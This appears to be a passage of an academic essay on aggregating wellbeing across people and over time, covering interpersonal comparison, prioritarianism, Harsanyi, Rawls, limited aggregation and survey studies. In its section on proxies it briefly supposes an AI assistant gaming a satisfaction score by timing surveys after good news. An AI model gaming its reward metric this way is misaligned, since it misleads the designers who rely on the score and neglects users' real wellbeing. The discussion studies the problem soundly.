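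Matt, Shilov and Bolognani (2026), in *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment*, also doubt that an operator can compare households fully. Wholesale markets treat units of energy as comparable because they have a price, but a household may use its power for anything from air conditioning to selling it back. Matt and colleagues also object to maximising Nash welfare, the product of the households' utilities, because a household can lose when the grid improves. Suppose this rule gives two households 7.5 kilowatts each, and an upgrade then allows either 7.7 each or 10 for one and 7 for the other. The rule selects the unequal split because its product is 70 rather than about 59, so one household drops to 7 kilowatts even though the upgrade could have helped both.

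Matt and colleagues prefer the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, which moves each household the same fraction of the way from its fallback to the most it could have without sharing the grid. If that maximum is the same for both households, each gets 7.7. The rule avoids comparing what a kilowatt is worth to each household, but it requires two reference points instead of one.

### Looking for a common unit

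Some economists think one person's wellbeing can't be compared with another's. Adler replies that we make such comparisons all the time as a matter of common sense, but accepts that how to make them raises contested ethical questions. Common-sense comparisons are most convincing when they concern levels of wellbeing in extreme cases. Few people would doubt that someone in constant pain is worse off than someone with a mild cold. Such comparisons aren't enough for a system that adds up wellbeing, which also has to determine whether a small gain for one person outweighs a small loss for another.

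*Interpersonally Comparable Utility* (Caradonna and Raines, 2026) argues that research since Sen has worked out what follows from comparing people's wellbeing, but hasn't explained when such comparisons are justified. The paper proposes that two people's utilities (numbers that represent their preferences) are comparable when they share a unit defined independently of what either person wants. In the simplest case, the unit is an extra amount of some good that everyone values in the same way at the margin, whatever else they have.

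More than one unit may qualify, and the choice of unit can reverse the ranking. Suppose Ann would pay £10 for an extra free hour and Ben would pay £40. A policy that takes one hour from Ben and gives Ann two produces a net gain of one hour but a net loss of £20. Caradonna and Raines accept that choosing between units takes further economic or ethical argument, and they don't claim that their numbers measure how anyone feels. A designer can use their theory to check whether adding up the numbers is consistent, but not to establish that a unit gained by Ann is as good for her as a unit gained by Ben is for him.

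### From 6 to 7 on a satisfaction scale

Surveys use a simpler unit, a point on a scale. Britain's Office for National Statistics asks people to rate their life satisfaction from 0 to 10, and researchers often average the answers. In *Individual utilities of life satisfaction reveal inequality aversion unrelated to political alignment*, Cooper, Fredrich and colleagues (2025) object that a step from 6 to 7 may not be worth the same to different people.

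In one attempt to anchor the wellbeing scale, 300 people in the UK rated the lives of five imaginary characters. The descriptions ranged from someone with a job she loves, close family and plenty of sport to someone too ill to work who always feels lonely. The median ratings were 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2. Ratings like these can show differences in how people use the scale. If Ann rates two of the characters at 4 and 8 while Ben rates them at 2 and 9, the same difference in wellbeing covers four of her points and seven of his. One of Ann's points is then worth 1.75 of Ben's, provided that they agree about how well the characters' lives are going. If Ben's ratings are further apart because he cares more about friendship, converting their scores this way would wrongly treat a difference in values as a difference in how they use the scale.

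The same doubt applies to one person at different times. Someone who rates her life a 7 at age 25 and again at 35 may be equally well off at both ages, or she may have raised her standards as her life improved. Asking her to rate the same characters both times would help, but it would not show whether she had changed her use of the numbers or her view of a good life. A system that adds up her wellbeing over those ten years has to make an assumption about how her ratings at different ages compare.

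Cooper and colleagues report three replies from defenders of averaging. First, asking for a number on an evenly spaced scale encourages people to treat the steps as equal. Second, statistical predictions of life satisfaction are about equally accurate all along the scale, which suggests that the steps are the same size throughout. Third, people can guess other people's scores fairly well, which would be hard if everyone used the scale in their own way. Cooper and colleagues answer that people might perceive the steps as equal and still care more about some than others.

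To test this, the researchers offered participants choices between a guaranteed outcome and a gamble on a better or worse life. Participants answered some questions as a patient and others as a policymaker choosing between equal and unequal outcomes for a population that included them, without knowing which outcome they would get. Excluding gambles that involved death, 79 per cent were averse to personal risk and 87 per cent to inequality. The researchers then calculated what level of satisfaction, if everyone in the UK had it, would be as good as the actual spread of scores. The estimates ranged from 5.69 to 6.99 depending on the method, compared with an actual average of 7.45.

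These figures may overstate the gap, because people tend to give tiny probabilities too much weight. A typical correction for this reduces the gap from 0.46–1.76 points to 0.30–0.74. The gambles also show how much people care about steps at the bottom of the scale compared with steps at the top, but they don't show whether Ann's step is as large as Ben's. To combine the participants' answers, the researchers rescaled them so that everyone had an equal "vote". This is reasonable, but it means the researchers chose how to compare people and did not measure how their wellbeing compares.

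### When a system pushes on the measure

An imperfect proxy, such as a satisfaction score or a kilowatt, can still rank options correctly. To rank them by the sum of wellbeing, the proxy must track everyone's gains on a common scale. For Nash welfare, Hall and colleagues show that it is enough for the proxy to rise in proportion to each person's gains above the reference point, even if the proportion differs from person to person. Exported power can meet this condition for households that are already exporting, because each extra kilowatt earns a household about as much as the one before.

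A proxy that works for measurement may still fail as a target. When a statistics office records life satisfaction, it gives nobody a reason to raise the score without improving wellbeing. But if a company rewards an AI assistant for raising its users' scores, the assistant might find that the easiest way is to send the survey just after users get good news. Optimisation favours whatever raises the score most easily, even if it doesn't improve wellbeing.

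Neth's *Against Proxy Optimization* examines a model by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) in which the proxy covers only some of the things that matter. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another. If a system maximises the proxy, everything the proxy leaves out ends up at its lowest possible level, because the system can raise its score by taking any resources those things still have.

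One of Neth's examples can be adapted to Ann and Ben. Let x be Ann's wellbeing and y be Ben's, with neither able to fall below 0, and suppose resources limit them to

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20

Ann and Ben start at 3 each, a total of 6. The system measures only Ann's wellbeing. At first it can use spare resources to raise her to about 3.58 without affecting Ben, and the total rises to 6.58. After that, each gain for Ann lowers Ben's wellbeing, until she has 4.25 and he has 0. Ann's score has risen throughout, but the total has fallen to 4.25, well below where it started. Early success with a proxy is therefore weak evidence that optimising it further is safe.

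The outcome depends on the starting point. If Ann and Ben had started at 2 each, the total would have risen from 4 to 4.25. Neth argues that optimising a proxy eventually makes things worse than the status quo if the proxy omits something that is now above its minimum and matters so much that no gain elsewhere could make up for losing it. Both conditions seem likely to hold when the proxy omits another person's wellbeing. The result applies only to the long run and doesn't show how soon the damage begins. Neth thinks AI raises the stakes because developers optimise these systems hard and deploy them widely.

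Using several proxies helps only if together they cover what matters, and revising a proxy as it fails requires measuring things that were left out because they were hard to measure. Neth finds it more practical to stop optimising when things start to get worse and then look for a better proxy. But someone still has to notice the decline. Ann's score in the example would not show it, so the designer would have to hear about it from Ben.

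## How should wellbeing be added up across people?

Suppose a designer has solved these measurement problems and can measure the wellbeing of Ann, Ben and Cara on a single scale, where both levels and differences mean the same for everyone. She still needs a rule for combining their scores, and the main candidates can rank the options differently even with only three people and three options.

### Four rules and three options

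Option X gives Ann 10, Ben 10 and Cara 1. Option Y gives them 6 each, and option Z gives them 9, 8 and 3.5. Writing w₁, w₂ and w₃ for the three people's wellbeing, and setting the reference point r for Nash welfare at 0, the rules score the options as follows:

| Rule | Formula | X | Y | Z | Best |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utilitarian sum | w₁ + w₂ + w₃ | 21 | 18 | 20.5 | X |
| Prioritarian rule with square roots | √w₁ + √w₂ + √w₃ | 7.32 | 7.35 | 7.70 | Z |
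| Maximin | the lowest of w₁, w₂, w₃ | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | Y |
| Nash welfare | (w₁ − r)(w₂ − r)(w₃ − r) | 100 | 216 | 252 | Z |

Moving from X to Z lowers Ann and Ben's combined wellbeing by 3 units and raises Cara's by 2.5, so the sum falls by half a unit. Adding the square roots instead makes a small gain for someone at 1 count three times as much as the same gain for someone at 9, so Cara's gain outweighs Ann and Ben's losses.

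The square root is only one way to express priority. Adler defines a prioritarian rule as one that transforms each person's wellbeing score and adds up the results. The transformed score must rise with wellbeing, but more slowly the better off the person is. Using −1/w instead of √w gives more priority to the worse off. X then scores −1.20, Y −0.50 and Z −0.52, so Y ranks first.

Adding the logarithms of people's wellbeing gives the same ranking as Nash welfare with r = 0, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. But with r = 2, Y scores 64 and Z scores 63, and X is excluded because it would leave Cara below her reference point. The argument for Nash welfare is that it doesn't need a common unit of wellbeing, an advantage that matters less to a designer who can already compare people fully.

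Maximin ranks 6, 6, 6 equal to 9, 9, 6, even though the second option is better for two people and worse for nobody. A refinement called *leximin* breaks such ties by comparing the next worst-off person in each option, and so on upwards.

Adler compares these rules by asking when a "leaky" transfer is an improvement under each. In a leaky transfer, some wellbeing is lost as it moves from a better-off person to a worse-off one. Suppose a policy starts from X, takes 1 unit from Ben and passes part of it to Cara. Under the sum, this is never an improvement. Under the square-root rule, it is an improvement if at least 0.35 of a unit reaches Cara. Under leximin, it is an improvement however little reaches her, which is Adler's main objection to leximin.

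Another family of rules ranks people from worst-off to best-off and gives worse-off people larger weights, such as 3, 2 and 1 for three people. Adler objects that the verdict can then depend on people the policy doesn't affect. Suppose a policy lowers Ann from 8 to 6 and raises Cara from 2 to 3.2, without affecting Ben. If Ben is at 10, the weighted total falls from 32 to 31.6. If he is at 4, it rises from 22 to 23.6. The sum and the prioritarian rules avoid this, so a system that uses them can decide a case that affects only two people without knowing how everyone else is doing.

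### Harsanyi's argument for the sum

Some economists had attacked the old idea that social welfare is the sum of people's utilities, and Abram Bergson had proposed that analysts choose whatever formula matched their own values. In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955), John Harsanyi argued that a few assumptions about rational choice lead back to a sum. His aggregation theorem has four steps.

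1. Each person can rank lotteries, meaning options whose results depend on chance, and these rankings satisfy the *expected-utility axioms*. The person can compare any two lotteries, and her preferences never run in a circle. No outcome is so good or so bad that even the tiniest chance of it decides everything. If she prefers one lottery to another, she still does when each is mixed in the same proportion with a third (the *independence* axiom). It follows that numbers, called utilities, can represent her preferences, so that she always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.
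2. The ranking made on behalf of the whole group satisfies the same axioms, so it has a utility of its own, W.
3. If every person is indifferent between two lotteries, the group's ranking is indifferent too. This is *Pareto indifference*.
4. W must then be a weighted sum of the individual utilities, a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + a₃u₃, plus a constant that makes no difference to the ranking.

An example with two people shows why these steps leave no room for a bonus for equality. Suppose a fair coin decides whether Ann gets 9 and Ben 1, or the reverse, and that these numbers are their utilities. The alternative is 5 each for certain. Both people expect 5 either way, so both are indifferent, and by Pareto indifference the group must be indifferent as well. By the second step, the coin toss is worth the average of its two possible results:

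W(5, 5) = ½W(9, 1) + ½W(1, 9)

If W treats Ann and Ben alike, then W(9, 1) and W(1, 9) are equal, so both equal W(5, 5). An even split is therefore worth as much as an uneven one with the same total.

The theorem does not require equal weights. *Harsanyi's simple “proof” of utilitarianism* compares the result to an election in which everyone has a vote but some votes may count for more. Harsanyi argued separately for equal weights. He thought that someone judging impartially should choose as if she had an equal chance of being any member of the group. Her expected wellbeing is then the group's average, which is 7 for X, 6.83 for Z and 6 for Y. With a fixed number of people, the average and the sum always rank the options the same way.

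However, Amartya Sen pointed out that the utilities in the theorem represent people's preferences about risk, so they may not measure wellbeing. If everyone is so cautious that the utility of an outcome is the square root of the wellbeing it brings, adding up utilities is the same as using the square-root rule and favours Z. The theorem supports adding up wellbeing only if a person's willingness to take risks for an outcome shows how good it is for her. That is plausible for small risks, but a cautious person might avoid the risk of a bad life even when taking it would raise her expected wellbeing.

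The argument also works best when people agree about probabilities. Suppose Ann and Ben each want to bet their savings against the other, because each is 90 per cent sure of winning. The bet raises each person's expected wellbeing by their own estimate, but they can't both be right, so someone judging for the group doesn't seem bound by their agreement. Later work found that Harsanyi's result does not extend well to cases where people assign different probabilities.

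### Tossing a coin for a kidney

In 1967 Peter Diamond objected to the second step of the theorem. In a common version of his example, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Ben, with equally strong claims to it. Whoever gets the kidney will have a wellbeing of 9, and the other will have a wellbeing of 1. Giving it to Ann is as good as giving it to Ben, so the independence axiom implies that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to Ann. Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a fair chance.

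A utilitarian can reply that Ben gains nothing from a chance of a kidney if he doesn't get one. With or without a coin toss, one patient gets a kidney and the other doesn't. A toss might still have good effects, such as preventing favouritism or sparing Ben some resentment, but a utilitarian can include those in the sum. Another reply is that "Ann gets the kidney after a fair toss" and "Ann gets the kidney because the surgeon likes her" are different outcomes, so preferring the toss doesn't break the axiom. This works, but if theorists can redescribe outcomes whenever an axiom gives an unwelcome answer, the axiom rules out very little.

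*Fairness and randomness in decision-making* describes the philosopher John Broome's view that a claim is a duty owed to a particular person. Meeting one person's stronger claim does not discharge the duty to someone with a weaker one, because one person's good cannot simply make up for another's loss (the *separateness of persons*). This may explain why Ben still seems to be owed something even if Ann gets the kidney.

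Supporters of the toss have to explain why the hospital shouldn't toss again. Once Ann has won the first toss, Ben no longer has a chance, and a second toss would give him one. The natural answer is that he has already had his chance, but an automated system can act on this answer only if it keeps a record of the first toss.

The disagreement is about when to judge fairness. An *ex ante* judgement looks at people's expected wellbeing before the uncertainty is settled, and an *ex post* judgement looks at what they end up with. Applying maximin in both ways shows the difference:

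| Option | Sum of expected wellbeing | Lowest expected wellbeing (ex ante) | Expected wellbeing of whoever ends up worst off (ex post) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann gets 9 and Ben gets 1 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| A coin decides who gets 9 and who gets 1 | 10 | 5 | 1 |
| A coin decides whether both get 9 or both get 1 | 10 | 5 | 5 |

The sum ranks the options equally. Ex ante maximin ranks tossing a coin for the 9 above giving it to Ann, as Diamond does. Ex post maximin does not rank the toss any higher, but it ranks the option in which Ann and Ben get the same outcome above both. A navigation app that draws lots for the slow road treats drivers equally ex ante, even if one of them sits in traffic all week.

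### Why give priority to the worse off?

Derek Parfit, who named the priority view, held that benefiting people matters more the worse off they are. He compared the badly off to people high on a mountain, who find it harder to breathe whether or not anyone lives lower down. On this view, Cara's claim in option X depends on how bad her life is, and would be just as strong if Ann and Ben did not exist.

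This separates priority from a concern for equality as such. Suppose a policy reduced Ann and Ben from 10 to 1 and left Cara at 1. Someone who values equality for its own sake has to say that this would be better in at least one respect. Parfit called this the levelling-down objection. Under the square-root rule, the score falls from 7.32 to 3 and nothing counts in the policy's favour.

Adler argues that giving priority to the worse off allows a balance between total wellbeing and its distribution. The utilitarian sum does not change when a transfer narrows the gap between two people without reducing the total, while leximin favours a gain to the worst-off person at almost any loss to others. Prioritarian rules fall between the two. They give results close to the sum when the transformation applied to wellbeing is nearly a straight line, and close to leximin when it is very sharply curved.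 Adler regards how sharply to curve it as an ethical choice, and says that in a legal system the authority to make it belongs to officials or institutions such as an elected president or a legislature. A company that writes an objective for an AI system makes the same choice without that authority.

Risk is the main difficulty for prioritarians. If a coin toss decides which of Ann and Ben gets a wellbeing of 9 and which gets 1, the square-root rule scores either result at 4. It ranks a policy that gives each of them 4.5 for certain higher, at 4.24, even though the toss gives each an expected wellbeing of 5. A prioritarian could avoid overruling them both by applying square roots to expected wellbeing instead. The toss then scores 4.47, which beats 4.9 each for certain (4.43). But either result of the toss scores only 4, so this version ranks a gamble above a policy that is certain to turn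 out better by the same standard. Adding up wellbeing without square roots avoids both problems, because the sum of expected wellbeing equals the expected value of the sum. This is a considerable advantage for a system that makes most of its decisions under uncertainty.

John Rawls shared Harsanyi's starting point but reached a different conclusion. *Blinding to Circumvent Human Biases* explains his *veil of ignorance*, a thought experiment in which people choose principles for their society without knowing their own class, race, gender, abilities or psychology. Harsanyi would have them assume an equal chance of being anyone, but Rawls denied that they had any basis for such probabilities. He also argued that they are choosing once, for their whole lives, and must be able to keep the agreement whatever position they turn out to have. He therefore thought it reasonable to make the worst position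 as good as possible rather than gamble on being Ann or Ben in option X.

Rawls proposed maximin for the basic structure of society, not as a rule for every decision. Scholars disagree about whether that structure includes private companies or only institutions with legal power to coerce. His condition, as quoted in *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles*, is that inequalities must be "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged members of society", but it comes after equal basic liberties and fair equality of opportunity. He also applied it to resources such as income and opportunities, not to wellbeing scores. A designer who uses maximin to share out an assistant's help among its users is extending Rawls's idea and needs a further argument for doing so.

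### One technician and millions of viewers

These rules can all give troubling answers when many people have a little at stake and one person has a great deal. In an example by the philosopher T. M. Scanlon, equipment has fallen on a man called Jones in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is receiving extremely painful electric shocks. Freeing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for fifteen minutes, and the match has an hour left. Most people think the station should free him at once, however many people are watching.

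Suppose Jones would be at 6 if the station freed him now and at 1 if he had to wait, while an interruption would lower each viewer from 7 to 6.999. Maximising the sum means making Jones wait if there are more than 5,000 viewers. The threshold rises to about 7,700 under the square-root rule and about 12,500 under Nash welfare with a reference point of 0. A World Cup audience is far larger than any of these numbers. Giving priority to the worse off increases the number of viewers needed to outweigh Jones, but a large enough audience still does. Hart points out that if harms can be added up without limit, this follows even if each viewer would suffer no more than a fleeting itch.

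Maximin requires freeing Jones, but it would also require interrupting the match to give him even the slightest relief. *Double Threshold Prioritarianism* gives two medical cases that show why it is hard to reject adding up wellbeing altogether. Many people would cure one person of life-threatening pancreatic cancer rather than 40 million people of a half-hour headache. But it doesn't seem obviously wrong to treat two people with fractured arms instead of one person with a fractured leg.

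*Limited aggregation* tries to accommodate both reactions. Scanlon suggested that numbers matter only when the smaller harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the larger one. *How should we aggregate competing claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) develops this into a principle called Aggregate Relevant Claims. Everyone with something at stake has a claim to be helped, and the claim is stronger the more they would gain and the worse off they would otherwise be. A claim is relevant if it is strong enough compared with the strongest competing claim. The decision-maker sets aside irrelevant claims, adds up the strength of the rest, and helps the group with the larger total. On this view, enough people facing life in bed can outweigh one person facing death, but no number of people facing a very minor harm can.

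In *On limited aggregation*, Tomlin (2017) tests the view with three kinds of harm. Tomlin assumes that saving ten people from severe impairment outweighs saving one from death, that saving ten from mild impairment outweighs saving one from severe impairment, and that mild impairment is not relevant to death. These assumptions produce a circle in which ten severe impairments outweigh one death, 100 mild impairments outweigh the ten severe ones, and one death outweighs the 100 mild ones.

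Adding an option can also change which of the others is best. If a rescuer can save either 100 people from mild impairment or ten from severe impairment, she should save the 100. If she is also given the option of saving one person from death, the claims of those facing mild impairment no longer count, and she should save the ten. Defenders reply that letting someone die to prevent mild impairments would be disrespectful to that person, while letting them die to prevent severe ones would not. Tomlin finds their replies to these two objections convincing, at least for a theory about whom to save. A theory about which outcomes are better is harder to defend, because it would have to deny that whenever A is better than B and B is better than C, A is better than C.

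Tomlin's own objection concerns groups whose members have different claims. Suppose a lifeboat is heading for the 100 people when the crew learn that someone in that group is dying. If relevance depends on the strongest claim in either group, the 100 mild claims no longer count, and the choice is between one death and ten severe impairments. The crew must then turn round and save the ten, because they have learned that they could also save a life by continuing.

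The obvious repair is to compare each claim only with those on the other side. Tomlin then imagines one dying person against ten people facing severe impairment, whose combined claims are slightly stronger. One person facing mild impairment is added to the dying person's side, and a billion such people are added to the other. The single mild claim counts because it is compared with severe impairments, but the billion identical claims don't, because they are compared with a death. The single claim can therefore change the decision, so that the rescuer saves two people instead of a billion and ten. Tomlin tries two further versions and fears that no version can avoid both kinds of result.

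Another objection, from Horton, is that some versions of limited aggregation imply that if two losing groups combine, and the two groups that beat them also combine, the losers can become the winners. *Limited Aggregation's Non-Fatal Non-Dilemma* argues that defenders cannot avoid this implication but can accept it. In practice, a hospital or an automated system that handles many requests could help different people depending on whether it decides them one at a time or together.

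Although these objections don't show that Jones should wait, they make limited aggregation hard to write as an objective function, because the weight of a claim depends on what else could be done at that moment. An ordinary reward scores each outcome independently of the alternatives. A designer could approximate limited aggregation by comparing the claims in each decision before adding anything up, or by maximising the sum subject to a welfare floor. A floor is simpler but cruder, because it would protect Jones only if waiting took him below the minimum.

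### What people choose

Manski (2025) argues in *What is the General Welfare?* that economists usually assume society should add up people's welfare, without asking whether people would choose that rule. He sees Harsanyi's and Rawls's thought experiments as attempts to argue that everyone should agree on a rule, even though people may care about distribution in many different ways.

Cooper and colleagues put this question to people using the imaginary lives and gambles described earlier. They recruited 300 people online on 9 April 2025, with quotas for age, sex and party support, and analysed 297 of the responses. When participants answered as policymakers, they chose between two policies. One gave everyone the same kind of life, for example one that participants typically rated 6 out of 10. The other gave some people a better life (an 8) and the rest a worse one (a 4). At first, the second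 policy would leave half the population worse off. Each time a participant refused it, the researchers reduced that share, to one in five, then one in ten, and eventually one in a million.

Including the questions about death lowers the share of participants averse to inequality from 87 to 82 per cent. In each of the three choices between living situations, the median participant refused the unequal policy when one in five people would lose out and accepted it when one in ten would. When one in five would lose out, the unequal policy in the example gives an average satisfaction of 7.2, so refusing it means giving up 1.2 points for everyone to be at 6.

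Most participants (73 per cent) were more averse to inequality than to personal risk. In the equivalent personal gambles, the median participant refused a 50 per cent chance of the worse outcome but accepted a 20 per cent chance. The greater aversion to inequality is a problem for Harsanyi's equal-chance argument, which treats choosing for a group as a gamble over one's own place in it. Aversion to inequality was not significantly correlated with political views (−0.05).

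The 87 per cent figure includes people with only a slight aversion. Someone who turned down the unequal policy at 50 per cent, where the averages are equal, and accepted it at 20 per cent would count as averse even if she would have accepted it at 49 per cent. A utilitarian could also deny that participants gave up any wellbeing. If falling from 6 to 4 loses much more wellbeing than rising from 6 to 8 gains, refusing the unequal policy may increase total wellbeing while reducing average satisfaction scores. The study measured stated choices in one country, and Cooper and colleagues recommend human supervision for any AI system that relies on such figures.

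Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested how people choose a principle for an AI assistant. Across five online studies, they recruited 2,508 people to play a game in which four players each harvest trees from their own field, and some fields have many more trees than others. The other three players were bots, although most participants believed they were human. Each participant's bonus depended on their own harvest. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would add as many trees as possible to the harvest, which meant helping players with good fields, or help the most disadvantaged players. Some knew which field they had before choosing, and others chose without knowing, behind a "veil of ignorance".

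In the first four studies, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were between 2.2 and 9.3 times as high behind the veil. The odds ratio in the second study was 2.6, which means that if half of the people who knew their field chose that principle, 72 per cent of those behind the veil would do so.

The researchers then gave participants a new field and asked whether they would choose the same principle again. In the second study, some people who had chosen to help the disadvantaged now had a selfish reason to switch. Among them, 66 per cent of those who had chosen behind the veil kept their choice, compared with 30 per cent of those who had known their field. Among people who had chosen the largest total and now had a selfish reason to switch, only about three in ten kept their choice, with or without the veil.

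Weidinger and colleagues attribute the effect mainly to fairness. In the first study, whether people mentioned fairness when explaining their choice accounted for 51 per cent of the variation in choices behind the veil, and attitudes to risk accounted for 6.5 per cent. But participants gave these explanations after choosing, so some may have been justifying a decision made for other reasons. The veil also had an effect in the fourth study, in which participants knew that the other players were bots, with nothing to gain from fair treatment. In the fifth study, the researchers replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and the veil made no significant difference. The word "disadvantaged" in the descriptions may therefore explain part of the effect.

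The researchers call the principle of helping the disadvantaged "prioritarian", but also describe it as raising the lowest outcome, which is closer to maximin. Participants had only two principles to choose from, so their choices don't show whether they supported maximin or a milder priority like the square-root rule. Weidinger and colleagues suggest offering a mixed principle that guarantees the worst off a minimum and otherwise maximises the total, since people in some earlier experiments on dividing wealth preferred that.

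## How should wellbeing be added up over time, and does the order matter?

A filling hurts, but most people think having one is reasonable because it prevents worse pain later. It would be much harder to justify drilling Ann's teeth to spare Ben a toothache. In both cases a small loss brings a larger gain, but Ann would get nothing in return.

### Losses within a life and between lives

Brink (2010), in *Prospects for Temporal Neutrality*, explains this difference by compensation. Someone who bears a loss and enjoys the later gain is compensated automatically, but if Ann loses and Ben gains, Ann is compensated only if Ben gives her something back.

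John Rawls objected to summing wellbeing across people because he thought utilitarians were taking the way a sensible person trades off the parts of her own life and applying it to a whole society, as if everybody in it were one person. He wrote, "Utilitarianism does not take seriously the distinction between persons". Robert Nozick added that someone who has to suffer for the benefit of others has only one life and receives no greater good in exchange.

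Thomas Nagel agreed with this criticism but thought that caring about other people resembles caring about your own future. In *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), he argued that someone who ignores her future fails to see the present as one time among many, and someone who ignores other people fails to see herself as one person among many. Ben's interests therefore give Ann reasons to act, as her own future interests do. Nagel still doubted that we may combine different people's interests as we combine the moments of one life. Brink thinks the comparison makes this doubt hard to maintain. If the comparison holds, and we may accept a loss at one moment of a life for a larger gain at another, it seems we may also accept a loss to one person for a larger gain to another.

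The comparison can also raise doubts about trade-offs within a life. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick asked why anyone should care more about her own future feelings than about other people's. If Ann saves for retirement at 25, she gets the money back only when she is older. Perhaps the 25-year-old Ann is no better compensated than if the money had gone to Ben.

Brink replies that it is unclear who would be owed this compensation. A momentary stage of Ann doesn't last long enough to receive anything. Her twenties do, but each moment of her twenties also belongs to many other periods of her life, such as her youth or her years in a particular job, and there is no obvious way to choose between them. Many things that make a life go well, such as completing a long project, also take time. Brink concludes that the natural unit is the whole person. This is a good argument against compensating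 momentary stages, but less convincing against comparing long, recognisable periods such as childhood and old age.

Derek Parfit's reply to Rawls starts from what makes someone the same person over time. On his view, personal identity consists in psychological links, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an earlier intention, and in overlapping chains of these links. No fact beyond these links determines whether the old Ann is the same person as the young one. The links come in degrees and usually weaken over long periods.

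This view has two opposing implications for fairness. If Ann at 70 has few links to Ann at 20, making the young Ann suffer to benefit the old Ann looks a little like making one person suffer to benefit another, which is a reason to care about how wellbeing is distributed within a life. But if the unity of a life is less deep than we thought, the boundary between Ann and Ben may matter less too, which weakens the objection to letting Ben's gain outweigh Ann's loss. Parfit saw the second implication as support for utilitarianism.

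McKerlie (1997) argues in *Priority and Time* that the second implication depends on two assumptions. One is that we value the unity of a life because of identity itself, rather than because of the memories and plans that connect its parts. The other is that identity could matter only if it were something more than those connections. McKerlie questions both. If Ann's memories and plans were what mattered, discovering that her identity is nothing more than them would not make the boundary between her life and Ben's less important.

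### Living every life in turn

Another proposal deliberately removes the boundary between lives. The philosopher William MacAskill asks readers to imagine living through every human life, one after another, in order of birth. Someone deciding for a group would choose as if she were going to live the life of every person affected. In Harsanyi's thought experiment, by contrast, the chooser has an equal chance of being each person. The idea of living every life goes back at least to the philosopher C. I. Lewis in the 1940s, and Loren Fryxell later named it "live every life once".

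If she simply adds up the moments, she gets the utilitarian sum. The exercise makes it harder to ignore people who haven't been born yet, since a chooser who pollutes a river will eventually have to drink from it. But the compensation is imaginary. Under policy C in the table for Ann and Ben, the chooser lives through Ben's two periods at 1 and also gets Ann's two periods at 9, while Ben gets only his own. Rawls's complaint therefore applies directly to the thought experiment.

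The chooser may also care about order and prefer that things improve. If Ann was born first, policy C gives the chooser 9, 9, 1, 1, and if Ben was born first, it gives her 1, 1, 9, 9. She would prefer the second sequence, although the order of their births makes no difference to how well either life goes. If she liked improvement enough, she might even make the first life worse so that the second felt like a relief. This would harm one person and benefit nobody, contrary to the Pareto principle. To avoid this, she must be indifferent to the order in which she lives the lives, even if she cares about the order of events within each one.

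### Is a life the sum of its moments?

Sidgwick thought that the timing of a benefit should make no difference in itself. "Hereafter as such is to be regarded neither less nor more than Now", he wrote. He allowed people to prefer a present good because it is more certain, or to spend more on a later period because they will be better able to enjoy it then. Both preferences fit his view because they depend on how much good people can expect. Many systems give later rewards less weight simply because they come later, as the next section discusses.

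The value of a life isn't necessarily the sum of the value of its moments. The philosopher David Velleman argued that the shape of a life can also matter. A person who struggles and then succeeds may have a better life than one who succeeds and then fails, even if their good and bad years add up to the same amount. Velleman also observed that a happy adulthood can compensate for an unhappy youth without making the youth any happier, so the extra value belongs to the life as a whole.

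Brink thinks Sidgwick's principle is compatible with the idea that a life is better if it improves over time, though he doesn't defend that idea. Someone who puts the good years last because this makes her whole life better is equally concerned about every part of it. The principle rules out caring about timing only if timing makes no difference to the value of the life.

One simple way to account for order is to sum a person's wellbeing over two periods and add half of the change from the first to the second. Under policy A, Ann's wellbeing goes from 9 to 1 and Ben's from 1 to 9, so each has a sum of 10. With the adjustment, Ann's life is worth 10 − 4 = 6 and Ben's is worth 10 + 4 = 14. A designer who believes that the shape of a life matters would therefore not think that A treats them equally.

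If the adjustment for change is too large, a system could raise a student's score by making her first term miserable. Lowering her wellbeing in that term by 1 reduces the sum by 1 and increases the change by 1. If the adjustment adds half of the change, her score falls by half a unit, so a worse start never raises it. If it adds twice the change, her score rises by 1. An unadjusted sum avoids this danger, but only by treating Ann's decline and Ben's improvement as equally good.

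### Which sum comes first?

Now leave shape aside and suppose that a designer wants to give priority to the worse off by using the square-root rule. She can add up each person's wellbeing over both periods and then take the square root of each lifetime total. Or she can take the square root of each person's wellbeing in each period and add up all four results. For policy A, the first method gives √10 + √10 and the second gives √9 + √1 + √1 + √9. The policies score as follows:

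| Policy | Ann's two periods | Ben's two periods | Lifetimes first | Period by period |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9, 1 | 1, 9 | 6.32 | 8.00 |
| B | 4.5, 4.5 | 4.5, 4.5 | 6.00 | 8.49 |
| C | 9, 9 | 1, 1 | 5.66 | 8.00 |

If the designer adds up lifetimes first, A is best. Ann and Ben each have a total of 10 under A and 9 under B, so A is better for both of them. If she evaluates each period separately first, B is best because nobody ever falls to 1. The second method also ranks A and C equally because both contain two 9s and two 1s, even though Ann and Ben take turns at being badly off in A, while Ben is badly off throughout in C.

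The reversal happens because the square root of a sum is not the sum of the square roots. With the plain utilitarian sum, the designer can add across each row first or down each column first and still get 20, 18 and 20. The order still doesn't matter if she discounts the second period, as long as she uses the same discount factor for everyone. Once she gives priority to the worse off, she has to decide whether that means people whose lives are worse overall or people who are worse off in a given period.

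Maximin has the same problem. The lowest lifetime total is 10 under A, 9 under B and 2 under C, so A ranks first. The lowest score in any single period is 4.5 under B and 1 under both A and C, so B ranks first.

The choice of reporting period can therefore change what a system does. If a tutoring program applies the square-root rule to each pupil's wellbeing every week, it will avoid very bad weeks, even when a bad week would give a pupil a better term overall. If it applies the rule to each pupil's wellbeing over the whole term, it will let pupils take turns having bad weeks. A designer who chooses between weekly and termly figures for convenience might not notice that she is also choosing whether fairness is judged by the week or by the term.

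### Judging each period on its own

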